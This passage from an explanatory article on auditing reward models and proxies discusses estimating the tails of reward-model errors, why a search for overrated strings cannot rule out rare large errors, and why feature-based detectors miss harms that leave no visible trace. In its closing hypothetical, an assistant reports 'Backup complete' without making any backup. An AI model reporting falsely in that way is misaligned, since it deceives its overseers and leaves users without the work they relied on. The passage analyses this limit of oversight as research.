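which suggests that a is about 2. Four scores are far too few for a reliable estimate, so the auditor repeats the calculation with different values of k. If the tail really follows such a power law, the estimates should settle around one value.

The tail estimates never settled for ordinary chat text scored by the Starling reward model, so they give no evidence of a heavy tail. The results for random strings were mixed. The estimate stayed near 0.20 over part of its range but fluctuated elsewhere, and one probability plot showed a heavier tail than a bell curve's.

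These tools describe only the scores that the auditor has collected. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve, except that one text in a million receives an enormous error. A sample of 16,000 texts has a 1.6% chance of including such a text, and if it doesn't, every plot looks light-tailed. A search for overrated strings, like the one Kwa and colleagues ran, can find such an error but can't show that none exists among more than 10^2000 possible strings.

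The plots also show the distribution of scores, not of the errors that the theory is about. Light-tailed scores usually mean light-tailed errors, but equally large differences in true value could cancel out large errors. An auditor with a trusted judge can estimate the errors directly by subtracting the judge's ratings from the proxy's, starting with the highest-scoring outputs.

### Harm with no visible trace

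Several of these tests depend on features that a network has learned, and the features of a harmful output may look ordinary. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to use its features to recognise dogs as unfamiliar. The result was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats. A larger network helps with this kind of failure, since the difference between dogs and cats is at least present in the picture.

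No network can detect a difference that doesn't appear in the output, such as the poison in a burrito that looks safe in a photograph. Suppose a trusted assistant backs up a company's files every night and then writes "Backup complete". A new assistant writes the same message at the same time without copying anything. The messages have identical distributions, so precision and recall cannot distinguish the assistants, every density ratio is 1, and a judge who reads only the messages will rate them equally. Someone has to try restoring a file to find out which assistant made the backup.
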